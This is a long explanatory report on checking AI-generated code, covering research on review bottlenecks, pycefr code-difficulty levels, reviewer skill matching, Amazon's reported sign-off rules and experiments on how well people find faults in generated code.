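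More releases did not bring more use either. New apps on Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps received no more ratings in total over their first three months than earlier groups had. The share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. The economists can't say whether the extra apps were poor or people never came across them. In either case, a company that stopped reading code would release more software without necessarily gaining users.

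### Why ten times the code adds so little

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a standard model from economics. At each stage, the work that arrives from the stage before has to be combined with new effort, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. They write this as

```text
Y = (a·A^r + (1 − a)·H^r)^(1/r),   where r = (σ − 1)/σ
```

Y is the output of the stage, A is the work that arrives, and H is the effort that goes in. The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the arriving work. In the simplest case, AI produces all of A and people supply all of H.

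σ (sigma) is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the price of human effort rises by 1% relative to the price of code, producers increase their ratio of code to human effort by σ percent. The inputs are interchangeable when σ is very large, but when it is zero they are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. The economists estimate σ at 0.25, which means code and human effort are poor substitutes.

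A simple illustration uses equal weights. These are not the weights in the paper, but they keep the arithmetic short. With σ at 0.25, r is −3, and the formula becomes

```text
Y = (0.5·A^−3 + 0.5·H^−3)^(−1/3)
```

If A and H are both 1, Y is also 1. If AI then produces ten times as much code while people put in the same effort, A^−3 falls from 1 to 0.001 and the sum in the brackets becomes 0.5005. Output, Y, rises to about 1.26, an increase of 26%.

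Most of that gain comes early. Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply could not raise it by more than 26%, because the half of the sum that depends on people has not changed. If people then double their effort while the code stays at ten times its original level, output rises to 2.51. In this example, once code is plentiful, output grows almost exactly as fast as human effort.

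The weights that Demirer and colleagues fitted imply a larger gain from AI, with 0.75 on the arriving work and 0.25 on the new effort. With these weights, ten times the code raises output by 59%. But code has to pass through five such stages before release, and each stage shrinks the gain. If the first stage receives the 228% increase in lines that came with autocomplete, the formula gives about 54% more files (51% was observed), 30% more commits (36%), 19% more pull requests (11%), 13% more projects (14%) and 9% more releases (10%). The fit is good, but the economists chose the formula's two numbers to match those five observed increases.

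The economists used only the autocomplete figures, because autocomplete helps only with typing code. Agents did better than the same formula predicts. With agents that work alongside a developer, the numbers of files, commits and pull requests rose by much more than predicted, probably because agents also do some of the later work, such as assembling and summarising changes. The figure of 0.25 therefore describes how hard it was to replace people at stages that autocomplete left entirely to them. As agents take over more of those stages, human effort should limit output less, and the economists expect the gap between code and releases to narrow.

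### What happened to review inside companies

Many public projects on GitHub are hobbies, and a company might handle a large increase in code better. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied companies and could observe their code reviews directly, using data from Jellyfish, a service that companies use to track their engineers' work. In November they extended the study to 445 million events, involving 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026, according to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*. The estimates below come from the August version, which covered 718 firms up to March.

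Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton compared changes at a firm after adoption with changes over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted the tools. The comparison works if the firms would otherwise have developed alike. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing depended largely on how long each firm took over legal approval, security checks and trials, which should have little to do with how fast it was growing.

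After firms adopted agents, their engineers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Simpler assistants had much smaller effects. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms marked as complete in Jira, a project management program, once the code was in use. The increase in completed tasks was too small to distinguish from zero, and they could rule out anything above 12%. They found no sign that tasks had grown larger, which would have hidden a real improvement.

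Meanwhile, reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Chen and Stratton conclude that review is the bottleneck that keeps the extra code from becoming extra output. They found no measurable change in employment, so most of the added work presumably fell on existing staff.

The two studies agree that agents increase code much more than finished software, in large part because of the human work that comes later, but their estimates differ. Demirer and colleagues found that commits nearly tripled once developers had all three kinds of tool, whereas Chen and Stratton found a 20% increase after firms adopted agents. Much of that difference comes from who they counted. The first study follows individuals known to have started using a tool and gives occasional programmers as much weight as prolific ones. The second counts everyone at a firm that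 adopted a tool, including engineers who never opened it.

The two studies also differ on finished work. Releases rose by perhaps 30% in one, while the other found no clear increase in completed tasks. Neither measure is ideal, since a release, for example, can contain one small repair or a year of work. Chen and Stratton's evidence on review is better, because Demirer and colleagues inferred human bottlenecks from the way the gains shrink.

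Chen and Stratton's result supports Monperrus's claim that the review queue grows, but not the claim that review becomes a formality. Some reviewers at these firms may well have approved changes without looking, but on average reviewers left more comments and sent more code back, which they would hardly have done if most review had been a formality.

### Scarce does not mean unnecessary

The main objection to the argument from volume is that a long queue for review shows only that reviewers' time is scarce, not that the software would be just as good without them.

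Demirer and colleagues' economic model cannot settle whether a company could safely do without reviewers, because they assume an answer. They assume that when AI has only partly automated a stage, its output is worth nothing until a person has reviewed it, and that a fully automated stage needs no review. The model can therefore estimate only what a company would gain if it could safely do without reviewers. Chen and Stratton's data are more informative, since reviewers who send back more changes are presumably finding more to object to, but the counts don't show how many of those objections would have mattered to a customer.

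Supporters of checking behaviour can reply to this objection that the real choice is between a tired reviewer with forty pull requests to get through and an automatic system that runs thousands of scenarios an hour, not between careful reading and no check at all. If a company stops reading routine changes, its engineers can use the time to write better specifications and scenarios, which will also apply to every later version, while a review covers only one change.

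This is a good reply for a company that actually moves the hours from reading code to checking what it does. Some companies will be tempted just to approve code faster. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company that had committed to doubling the number of pull requests each engineer merged. A company can reach such a target by checking less, whether or not its software improves.

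The reply also barely addresses maintenance, the strongest reason for reading code. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) mentions an experiment with 151 professional developers in which some wrote code with AI help and others without. Different developers then extended the code, and the AI-assisted code was no harder to change, as far as the experiment could detect. That is encouraging, but the original developers had been free to read and tidy what the AI wrote. An experiment on code that nobody had read would be a fairer test of StrongDM's method.

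Monperrus's compromise, in which people read only the risky changes, depends on knowing which changes are risky. The upload page is an ordinary feature that an agent could approve under this scheme. Monperrus wants agents to call for a person when they are uncertain, but an agent that overlooked the two dots in a file name would not be uncertain. A company could instead require a security specialist to read any code that accepts files from strangers. This rule would have sent the upload function to a specialist without anyone first reading the code to judge its risk. Someone who understands security would still have to write the rule, and other people would have to recognise the changes it covers.

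Checking what software does instead of reading it also raises the question of who is responsible for code that nobody has read. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's method inverts how people assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is not ready for it. Monperrus thinks reviewers of individual changes are badly placed to settle ethical questions, such as whether a change invades users' privacy, so these questions belong in early decisions about what to build and in monitoring after release.

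This argument has some merit. A manager can answer for a decision to release software, and can show a court which scenarios the company ran and how they turned out. But if the software fails in a situation that no scenario covered, somebody will have to read the code to find out why. If that person relies on an AI agent and cannot read the code, the company has to trust the agent's explanation.

Checking behaviour still requires knowledge. Whoever writes the scenarios for the upload page has to know as much about customers and attackers as a good reviewer would, even if they never read any Python.

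## The case for matching code and tasks to the reviewer's skill

Programmers need knowledge that some of them don't have, whether they read generated code or judge it by its behaviour. *Skill matching* arranges the work around what each person knows. A company can have the model write code simple enough for its programmers to read, limit which tasks each programmer hands to an agent, or send each change to a reviewer who can judge it. Companies limited tasks and chose reviewers long before language models existed. Asking for code at a particular level of difficulty is newer, because a human author could hardly rewrite every function to suit every reader.

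### Code at a chosen level

Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona propose matching code to its reader's skill, using levels borrowed from the Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), the scale that European language schools use. The levels are A1 (beginner), A2, B1, B2, C1 and C2 (mastery). A programmer with B2 Python could ask a model to write a function or fix a bug at "Python level B2", much as someone learning German might ask for a text in simpler German. They also compare the idea to the Simple English Wikipedia, whose writers are supposed to keep to the 1,000 most common words and short sentences.

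To match code to the reviewer's skill, model developers could label their training code by level. Programmers starting a new project could choose a level in advance to suit the people who will work on it, and those on an existing project could measure the level of its code and have agents write at the same level. Programmers could also specify how detailed the comments should be and which human language they should be in.

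The comparison with language learning has a weakness, because a learner reading a simplified news story is trying to understand what its author meant, while a reviewer is looking for places where the code does something nobody meant. Simpler wording may not make these places easier to spot.

### How pycefr rates a program

The proposal needs some way to tell what level a piece of code is. Robles, Kula and colleagues (2022), in *pycefr*, describe a tool that does this for Python in four steps:

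1. It parses each file with Python's own parser, which turns the text into a tree showing, for example, that a certain `if` statement sits inside a certain loop. It does not run the program.
2. It searches the tree for *constructs*, the building blocks of the language, from a list of more than 100.
3. It looks up each construct in a table of levels and records the level, the file and the line.
4. It counts the constructs at each level. The highest level it finds is the level a programmer supposedly needs in order to understand and change the code.

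Suppose the upload page keeps a list called `sizes`, which holds the size of each file in kilobytes, and the programmer wants only the files under 1,000 kilobytes. A loop can do this:

```python
small = []
for s in sizes:
    if s < 1000:
        small.append(s)
```

So can a *list comprehension*, which packs the loop and the condition into one line:

```python
small = [s for s in sizes if s < 1000]
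```

The loop and the list comprehension produce the same list. In the loop version, the list, the simple `for` loop and the `if` statement are all A1, while the 2022 paper puts list comprehensions at B2. By that measure, a programmer at B1 could review the loop but not the one-line comprehension that replaces it.

The rule that the highest construct decides the level is strict. When Robles and colleagues ran pycefr on Requests, a popular Python library for communicating with websites, it found 13,360 constructs in 83 files. About 95% of them were at B1 or below, but 39 were at C2, so by this rule only a programmer at C2 could completely understand the library. The tool is also lenient, because it rates constructs individually and ignores how they fit together, so a thousand lines of tangled code would get a basic rating if every construct in them was basic.

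### Where the levels come from

To set the levels, Robles and colleagues first noted the order in which several Python textbooks introduce each construct. Two of them then drafted a level for each construct, and the whole group discussed the draft until they reached what they call "a certain agreement". They said that their evaluation of the levels was unfinished and that the right level might depend on context. Users can change any level in a configuration file.

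Pycefr was tried in a university course on computer networks with 33 students, who got an eight-hour introduction to Python up to level B1. Some students handed in work with list comprehensions and other constructs above that level, which they told their teachers they had copied from the internet. The tool was therefore good at finding code that students had not learned to write, but the course did not test what they could understand.

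Rojpaisarnkit, Robles and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Identifying Code Proficiency through the Analysis of Python Textbooks*, compared the levels with the order in which 12 introductory books present Python constructs, assuming that books teach easier things first. Of 604 first uses of a construct in a book, 40% appeared where the construct's level predicted, and 77% were no more than one level out. Agreement was worst from B2 upwards, where a company would most need to know whether a reviewer can cope with the code.

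By 2024, for example, the tool rated list comprehensions C1, but most of the books that covered them introduced them much earlier than that level implies, and the researchers suggested B1. People from largely the same research group have therefore placed the one-line filter above at B2, C1 and B1, so whether a programmer at B1 is fit to review it depends on which table the company uses.

Textbook order is also an indirect measure of difficulty. One book used `zip`, a function that pairs up items from two lists, on page 20 without explaining it. A direct test would have people at each level read code at each level and measure what they understood. Neither study did this, and nobody seems to have done it since.

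The limited evidence on readers suggests that a single scale will not suit everyone. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, a 2024 study, asked students whether generated code with list comprehensions resembled code they would write themselves. At Wellesley College, 20 of 33 students said it did, compared with 9 of 24 at Oberlin College. With so few students the gap could be chance, but the two colleges may well have taught different things. A company could allow for such differences by listing the constructs its own programmers know instead of using the standard levels.

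### What agents write

Before asking agents for simpler code, it makes sense to find out how advanced their code is. In *When is Generated Code Difficult to Comprehend?*, Temkulkiat, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2026) ran pycefr on code from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by coding agents. They kept only merged pull requests from Python projects with more than 100 GitHub stars. They had to leave out Claude Code and OpenAI Codex because these tools record their work under the human developer's name, which left Copilot, Cursor and Devin.

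The sample contained 591 pull requests from 145 projects, with 5,027 Python files. The tool, pycefr, could analyse only 3,441 files, from 524 pull requests. Nearly a third of the files were therefore lost, though Temkulkiat and colleagues describe the loss as slight. If pycefr fails more often on unusual code, some of the hardest code may be missing. In existing files, the researchers counted only the constructs the agent had added.

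| Level | Example | Share of constructs agents added |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | `if` statement | 35.72% |
| A2 | list inside a list | 54.39% |
| B1 | list containing a dictionary | 4.95% |
| B2 | list comprehension | 3.49% |
| C1 | generator (a function that produces values one at a time) | 1.07% |
| C2 | metaclass (code that controls how Python builds classes) | 0.38% |

The researchers then compared agents with people in 39 projects to which both had contributed, using 1,527 files from agents and 6,950 from people. The A levels accounted for more than 88% of constructs in both groups. Agents used slightly more C1 constructs (1.12% against 0.85%) and people slightly more C2 constructs (0.57% against 0.42%). Even differences this tiny are statistically significant in a sample this large.

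By this measure, agents did not write more difficult Python than people did. The comparison may understate the difficulty of both groups' code, because a project is less likely to merge code that its reviewers can't follow. It also covers agents from 2025, and newer ones may write differently. But *Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (2026) also found generated code roughly as readable overall as human-written code, though the two were hard to read for different reasons. This is a problem for the proposal, because if nine-tenths of the constructs are already basic, reviewers who struggle with generated code are probably struggling mostly with something else.

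Temkulkiat and colleagues found that 15% of the pull requests pycefr could analyse held about 88% of all the difficult (C-level) constructs. These 79 outliers contained from 8 to 339 such constructs each, with a median of 19 and an average of about 41. Among them, 38 added features, 22 fixed bugs and 10 reorganised existing code. Changes to the way a project is built had the highest average, 219, but that category contained only one pull request.

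### Why the average misleads

More than 90% of constructs are basic, but a reviewer has to approve a whole change and may miss a fault by misunderstanding just one construct.

In the main sample, C1 and C2 together made up 1.45% of constructs, so a construct picked at random has a 98.55% chance of being below C level. Suppose a change contains 100 constructs and each is C-level or not independently of the others. The chance that none of them is C-level is 0.9855 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 23%. The chance of at least one is therefore

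```text
1 − 0.9855^100 ≈ 0.77
```

or about 77%. For a reviewer at B1, B2 constructs are a problem too, which brings the share of difficult constructs to 4.94% and the chance of meeting at least one to over 99%.

These figures are too high, because the 79 outliers show that C-level constructs are not independent. They cluster in certain changes, so more changes have none. As an extreme case, suppose they come only in blocks of ten. A change with 100 constructs then has ten blocks, each with a 1.45% chance of being C-level, and the chance that it contains any falls to 1 − 0.9855^10, or about 14%. Real clustering is less regular, but the example shows that the same average could mean that most changes need an advanced reader or that few do, so a company has to rate a particular change to know whether a reviewer can read it.

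### Simple code with a subtle fault

The main objection to simplifying code is that code built from basic constructs can still have serious faults. The insecure upload function is already very simple, but a beginner could read it without seeing the danger.

Simple code can even be the riskier choice. A programmer who wants to keep only the small files might decide to delete the large ones from the list:

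```python
for s in sizes:
    if s >= 1000:
        sizes.remove(s)
```

If `sizes` is `[1200, 1500, 300]`, this leaves `[1500, 300]`. When Python removes 1200, the 1500 moves into first place, but the loop goes on to second place and never checks it. A test would miss this bug if its list had no two large files next to each other. The code is as easy to read as the correct loop, and a beginner would probably approve it. The list comprehension avoids the bug because it builds a new list instead of changing the old one. A team that banned list comprehensions to help its beginners would lose a safer way to filter and still allow this loop.

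Supporters can reply that they never claimed readable code was correct. A reviewer who struggles with the notation has less attention left for what the code does, and the person who knows what it *should* do is often not an expert programmer. Robles and colleagues point out that people outside computing write much of the scientific software in Python. A biologist might know that a filter should keep samples of exactly 1,000 cells and, if the code is readable enough, see that `s < 1000` leaves them out. A professional programmer would read the list comprehension easily but have no reason to question the limit.

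This is a good reply, but it limits the proposal to people who understand the problem and struggle mainly with the language. Simplification helps much less when a beginner doesn't know the language well or understand the dangers of file uploads. Simplification also makes code longer, as with the loop that takes four lines instead of the list comprehension's one, and reviewers already have too much to read.

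### Do people review simpler code better?

No experiment seems to have given reviewers the same faulty program at two levels of difficulty and counted the faults they found. Robles and Gonzalez-Barahona themselves listed the effect on security as an open question in 2024. In 2026, *Towards the Readability of LLM-Generated Codes through Multitask Representation Engineering* still described research on making generated code more readable as very limited.

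Matching code to the reviewer's skill may help. In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), developers generally reported understanding generated code less well than code they had written themselves. Eight participants, mostly novices, said this was because the code didn't match what they expected. For example, it used unknown functions or compact notation, or had too much complexity and detail. These are the participants' own explanations, and not having written the code may matter more than the notation.

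Saha, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether matching code to the reader's skill helps, in *Improving Code Comprehension through Cognitive-Load Aware Automated Refactoring for Novice Programmers*. They instructed a language model to rewrite programs for beginners by splitting up long functions, reducing nested loops and conditions, and choosing clearer names. Of twenty first-semester students, ten read the original programs and could search the web or ask ChatGPT for help. The other ten read the originals and then had the tool rewrite them. On a five-point scale, average ratings for understanding a program's purpose were 3.23 in the first group and 3.80 in the second. Ratings for identifying the main functions and their roles were 2.97 and 3.90.

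The students rated their own understanding, and those ratings can rise even if the students understand no more than before. Those with the tool also saw two versions of each program, and several praised the explanations that came with the rewrite, so the simpler code may explain only part of any improvement. None of the students had to find a fault in the code. One still couldn't follow a loop after the rewrite and suspected that the concept itself was the problem.

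The same study shows that simplifying existing code can break it. When Saha and colleagues simply asked a model to make 974 short programs more readable for beginners, 36 of the rewritten programs failed their tests. Half of these failures came from changes to the logic. For example, a model might "correct" a function called `avg` that returns `a + b` so that it returns `(a + b) / 2`. This breaks the program if the rest of it relies on the sum, and a beginner who sees only the new version has no reason to suspect a problem. More careful instructions cut such failures by more than half but did not eliminate them.

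Asking for simple code from the start avoids this problem, but the code may contain more mistakes. *How Natural Language Proficiency Shapes GenAI Code for Software Engineering Tasks* (Rojpaisarnkit, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on 164 short Python problems, written once in advanced English and once in simple English. The level of the code changed significantly only for GPT-4o. With simple English, the number of its solutions at A1 rose from 16 to 40, but the number at C1 or C2 barely changed, from 41 to 42. All three models made more mistakes with simple English. On the stricter set of tests, the share of correct solutions fell from 76.2% to 70.7% for GPT-4o, from 83.5% to 69.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 88.4% to 85.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

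This is weak evidence against the proposal, because the researchers simplified the English and never asked for simpler Python. The models are also well out of date, and current ones may easily follow a direct request for B1 code. A company could check the result with pycefr and send back anything above the chosen level, though it would still need to check separately that the code was correct.

Another approach is to leave the code alone and tailor the explanation to the reader. *TARS* (Todisco, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that asks programmers about their experience and role and adjusts its explanations accordingly. Eighteen people each studied four pieces of Java code, two with the assistant and two without. They finished 26% faster with it on average, but the difference was not statistically significant, and their descriptions of the code were about equally accurate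 either way. They liked the assistant and thought its explanations suited them. But a tailored explanation, like any other, can mislead a reviewer by describing what the programmer wanted instead of what the code does. If it says that the faulty loop above "deletes all large files", it hides the fault.

### Limiting what people delegate

A company can also leave the code as it is and restrict what each person asks an agent to do. The simplest rule would be to delegate only work whose result you can check. Some developers seem to follow a version of this rule already. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* reports that some accept a weaker understanding of generated code when it is not critical, simple or easy to verify. A beginner can reasonably have an agent write a script that renames copies of holiday photographs, because a glance at the folder shows whether it worked.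 The same beginner couldn't check a login page that way, because it can appear to work while letting strangers in.

Such a limit has to apply before the code exists, so pycefr can't help set it. The type of task doesn't help either, because 60 of the 79 outliers that Temkulkiat and colleagues found added features or fixed bugs, which is most of what programmers do. A limit based on what the software will handle and who would notice if it went wrong would be more useful. A company might let anyone delegate changes to the appearance of a page, but restrict anything that handles payments, passwords or files from strangers.

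The rule is hard to follow if you don't know your own limits. The programmer who asked for an upload page probably thought it was an easy job. A strict limit would also remove one of the main attractions of agents, since many people use them for technologies they don't know. For these reasons, it is probably better for the company to name the restricted areas than to let each programmer decide.

Matching can also help junior programmers. Robles and colleagues suggest that open-source projects rate their unfixed bugs so that newcomers can choose ones they can handle. This would leave experienced developers more time for harder work and give newcomers a way to learn.

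### Choosing the reviewer

If the person who requested the code can't judge it, someone else may be able to. Kamalı and colleagues list poor reviewer assignment among the long-standing problems of code review, and choosing the reviewer is one of five stages in the process they propose for generated code. Temkulkiat and colleagues advise maintainers to choose reviewers carefully for pull requests with many advanced constructs.

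Their figures suggest that this is practical, at least for difficult Python. If a project sent only the outliers to an expert, the expert would see about 15% of pull requests and nearly nine-tenths of the C-level constructs. Sending every change with even one such construct would add many more pull requests for little gain. So a project would do better to count the difficult constructs in a change than to apply pycefr's rule of rating code by its highest-level construct.

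But a reviewer needs more than knowledge of Python. According to Rojpaisarnkit and colleagues' 2024 paper, projects that assign bug fixes usually favour whoever has worked most on the affected file. That person is likely to know what other code depends on it. Neither this practice nor pycefr would have sent the upload function to a security specialist. But GitHub lets a project require named people to approve changes to particular files, so the company could have required a specialist's approval for changes to its upload code. This works best for existing code. When an agent creates a new file in an unexpected place, somebody has to recognise what it does before the right person can review it.

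Choosing better reviewers also adds to the bottleneck that Chen and Stratton found, because there are fewer experts than reviewers. A specialist who has to approve everything may do so without much thought.

### Senior sign-off at Amazon

A company can also match changes to reviewers by rank. In March 2026, after several outages on Amazon's shopping site, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would do this. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes an email in which Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly announced new limits on how engineers used AI. Junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

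Amazon denies reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the outages involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company blames user error and systems that let the error spread further than it should have.

Other reports don't fully match either version. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that a document prepared for a meeting about the outages had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor, but that the reference was removed before the meeting. CNBC reported that Treadwell also planned "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the shopping site. According to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*,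 this was a temporary measure covering about 335 critical systems. Amazon could slow down changes to critical systems without a special rule for junior engineers, so these reports don't settle whether the sign-off rule existed.

Whether or not Amazon adopted it, the reported rule is attractive because it is easy to state, it doesn't require rating the code, and senior engineers usually know more about the company's systems. But rank is only a rough guide to skill. A senior engineer who works on payments may know less about attacks on file uploads than a junior colleague on the security team.

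The rule would also depend on people saying when they have used AI, because it would apply only to AI-assisted changes. The Linux project could not get most of its contributors to do that. If nearly everyone uses AI, as JetBrains' survey suggests, honest labels would cover almost every change and no longer help senior engineers decide where to look. In the incident that Amazon describes, there was no AI-written code to sign off, and the engineer needed a colleague who knew that the wiki was out of date.

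A rule based on what a change can affect would avoid the labelling problem. Amazon says it made peer review mandatory for access to live systems after an earlier incident in its cloud business. That requirement applies whatever tool an engineer uses, although the peer may not be an expert.

### Competence as a legal requirement

The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires a form of skill matching. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk AI system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that these people can understand its limits, watch for signs of malfunction, avoid relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

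These duties would not have applied to the upload function. They cover only high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess whether people can repay a loan, and a coding assistant is not high-risk merely because it writes code. If a company used an agent to build software that ranks job applicants, an employer using the software would need competent people to oversee the rankings, but Article 26 would not require the programmer who approved the code to be able to read it.

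## Whether people find the faults in generated code

Putting a competent person in charge of checking code helps only if competent people notice its faults. All three views of how to check generated code depend in some way on how many faults readers catch. Requiring programmers to read the code makes sense if they catch enough to justify the time. Monperrus would drop most human reading, partly because readers seem to catch so few faults. Supporters of skill matching expect readers to catch more if they are well chosen or the code is simpler.

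Researchers call the share of faults that a reviewer finds the *hit rate*, and an objection to correct code a *false alarm*. They need to measure both, because a reviewer who rejected everything would have a perfect hit rate but be useless. To do this, they must know where all the faults are, which is easiest if they insert the faults themselves.

### Planted errors in three kinds of code

In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig compared how well people find errors in code they wrote, code they generated and code they have never seen. Their 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers who knew at least basic Java. Each participant wrote one short program by hand, produced another with a chatbot's help, and read only a description of what a third should do. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand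 that they would have to look for errors, because those who expected this might have studied the code unusually closely. The programs participants produced had to pass thorough tests before the experiment continued.

An experimenter then planted small errors in all three programs. One task was to turn a percentage into a grade, so a correct line might read

```java
if (percent >= 90) return "A";
```

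and the experimenter might change the 90 to 91. Elsewhere a plus might become a minus, or a condition its opposite. Participants saw the description and one example of the method in use, and marked whatever they thought was wrong without running the code. Each program they had produced contained four errors and the unfamiliar one contained five, so that nobody could stop at a known total.

| | Code they wrote | Code they generated | Code they had never seen |
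|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Wrong markings | 3 of 127 | 4 of 116 | 17 of 134 |

Oertel and colleagues report that participants found 11% more errors in code they wrote by hand than in code they generated, and took 20% less time. Both figures are relative. Participants found 124 of 140 errors in the handwritten code and 112 of 140 in the generated code. The 12 extra errors are 11% of 112, but the share of errors found differs by 8.6 percentage points.

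The gap looks larger on a third measure, the time a participant took per error found. The raw averages are 37 seconds for handwritten code and 60 for generated code, so handwritten code took 39% less time. But a few very slow people can raise such averages. The study's statistical model uses the logarithms of the times, which gives extreme values less weight, and also accounts for the task and the participant's experience. It estimates 32.5 seconds for handwritten code and 41.6 for generated code, a 22% reduction that is only just statistically significant. The evidence for a gap between generated and unfamiliar code is much stronger, since the model estimates 87.2 seconds for unfamiliar code.

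Having some part in producing the code helped a great deal, and having written it helped a little more. A colleague reviewing somebody else's pull request has had no part in producing the code, so the last column of the table is the best guide to that situation. The participants in that column missed a third of the errors in programs only one method long, although they knew that there were errors to find.

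They also raised more false alarms in unfamiliar code, about one for every two programs. A reviewer who performed the same way on 100 unfamiliar methods, ten of which contained one fault each, would find about seven faults and object to nearly 50 pieces of correct code. Real reviewers don't start out knowing that something is wrong, so they probably object less readily, but they may also miss more faults.

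### What the planted errors leave out

In this experiment, participants said they spotted 59% of the errors they found in handwritten code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in generated code. Someone who remembers typing 90 can notice that it has changed to 91 without understanding the grading rule.

This matters because faults in real generated code are there from the start. If the chatbot had originally written 91 and the participant had accepted it, the participant would remember 91 as correct. The 80% figure is therefore probably too high for faults that a model makes itself. The figure for unfamiliar code does not have this problem, but the planted errors were still fairly easy to find because most made the program contradict an on-screen description. A description of the upload page would not have mentioned two dots in a file name, so comparing the code with it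 would not have revealed that fault.

The tasks were also tiny, and the chatbot was limited even for its time. It ran Qwen3-32B, a model small enough for the researchers to host themselves, with reasoning mode switched off. Every time they tried it on the grading task, its first attempt failed. Participants often had to correct its work, which presumably taught them something about the code. A better model needs less correcting, so its users may understand less of what it produces. Oertel and colleagues point out that users could instead understand more, if a better model writes code closer to what people expect.

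Generating the code was worthwhile for programs this small. Participants took about 25 minutes to write a program by hand and 15 minutes with the chatbot, and they then spent only half a minute longer looking for errors in the generated code. They also missed about one more error for every three programs. Whether that is acceptable depends on the error, but a thorough set of tests would probably have caught most of these in seconds.

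Participants who pasted the task description into the chatbot and kept most of its output were slower to find errors later. Ten participants admitted they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one described the procedure as "tests pass, zap, done".

Participants had some sense of how well they understood their programs. Each extra point they gave their understanding on a five-point scale went with about 20% less time per error. This mildly supports rules that tell programmers to hold back code they don't understand, although 18 of the 33 who gave ratings reported no difference in understanding between the program they wrote and the one they generated.

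### Can people explain what the assistant wrote?

The Linux rules call for contributors to defend their code, which is a different skill from spotting a changed number. Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested a similar skill in *More Code, Less Understanding?*. Their 69 participants, in Italy, Spain and Switzerland, were 47 students, 8 researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did one programming task with any AI tools they liked and another without AI, with up to 75 minutes per task. The tasks were larger than those in Oertel and colleagues' study. One was to add four features to a Snake game, and another was to build an application that manages a list of gift ideas.

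The researchers scored each program out of 100 by running it and checking off the features that worked. The median score was 35 without AI and 84 with it.

OpenAI's o1 language model then wrote questions about each participant's code, and the researchers discarded those that were trivial or made no sense. Some of the remaining questions were about which line performs a certain operation, and others were about why the participant had chosen a particular approach. Participants had 20 minutes to answer and could look at their code, but they could not use AI or search the web. The median share of correct answers was 100% for code written without AI and 87.5% for code written with it.

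That drop is smaller than it sounds, because participants had seven or eight valid questions each on average, and one wrong answer out of eight gives 87.5%. The study's statistical model, which uses every answer and adjusts for the task, the length of the program and the person's background, estimates that AI lowered the chance of a correct answer by about six percentage points, with a plausible range of one to eleven. The estimated effect was similar among the professionals and researchers alone, but with only 22 people it could easily have been chance.

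The drop was much larger than average on one task, in which a dozen master's students, about half of them using AI, wrote a set of tests for an existing program. Students with AI completed 90% of the work on average, compared with 46% for those without it, but answered only 55% of the questions correctly, compared with 93%. The group was very small, but the pattern is what one would expect if people learn about code mainly by struggling with it.

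Other experiments on understanding have had mixed results. Oertel and colleagues cite a study by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website, some with a chatbot and some with a coding agent. Those who used the agent did substantially worse on questions about what they had built. In a study by Qiao and colleagues, 15 people worked faster on an existing codebase with GitHub Copilot but understood it no better. Alakmeh and colleagues found no major difference in understanding among 21 people. The result for agents is the most worrying because agents now write much of the code, but the participants were students, and the study compared agents with chatbots, not with writing code by hand.

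Even with a loss of six points, it would be reasonable to expect programmers to explain their code, at least for programs someone can finish in an hour. But a person can explain code well and still miss what is wrong with it. In one question, o1 asked which part of a program checks whether a number is above a threshold. The programmer at the small company could have answered any question of that kind about the upload function, including where it saves the file and under what name, but the answers would not have mentioned `../settings.py`.

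### Security flaws nobody planted

The most often cited result on security dates from the days of Codex, an early OpenAI model for code. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) recounts how Perry and colleagues had 47 people solve security-related tasks. Those with the assistant wrote less secure code on four of the five tasks but rated it as more secure. Two other studies from that period cast doubt on this result, and nobody now uses the models that the three studies tested, yet writers still quote it as a fact about AI assistants in general. Sandoval and colleagues gave 58 students a single task in the language C and found that the assistant increased serious security bugs by 10% at most. Asare and colleagues studied 25 participants and found that GitHub Copilot made their code more secure on the harder of two problems.

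A much larger experiment has since found no significant difference in security between code written without AI, with the free version of Google's Gemini and with the paid version. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) asked 159 freelance developers, a third in each group, to build part of a website where users register, log in and manage a list of links. All of them knew they should pay attention to security. The researchers checked every submission for five common weaknesses, such as badly stored passwords.

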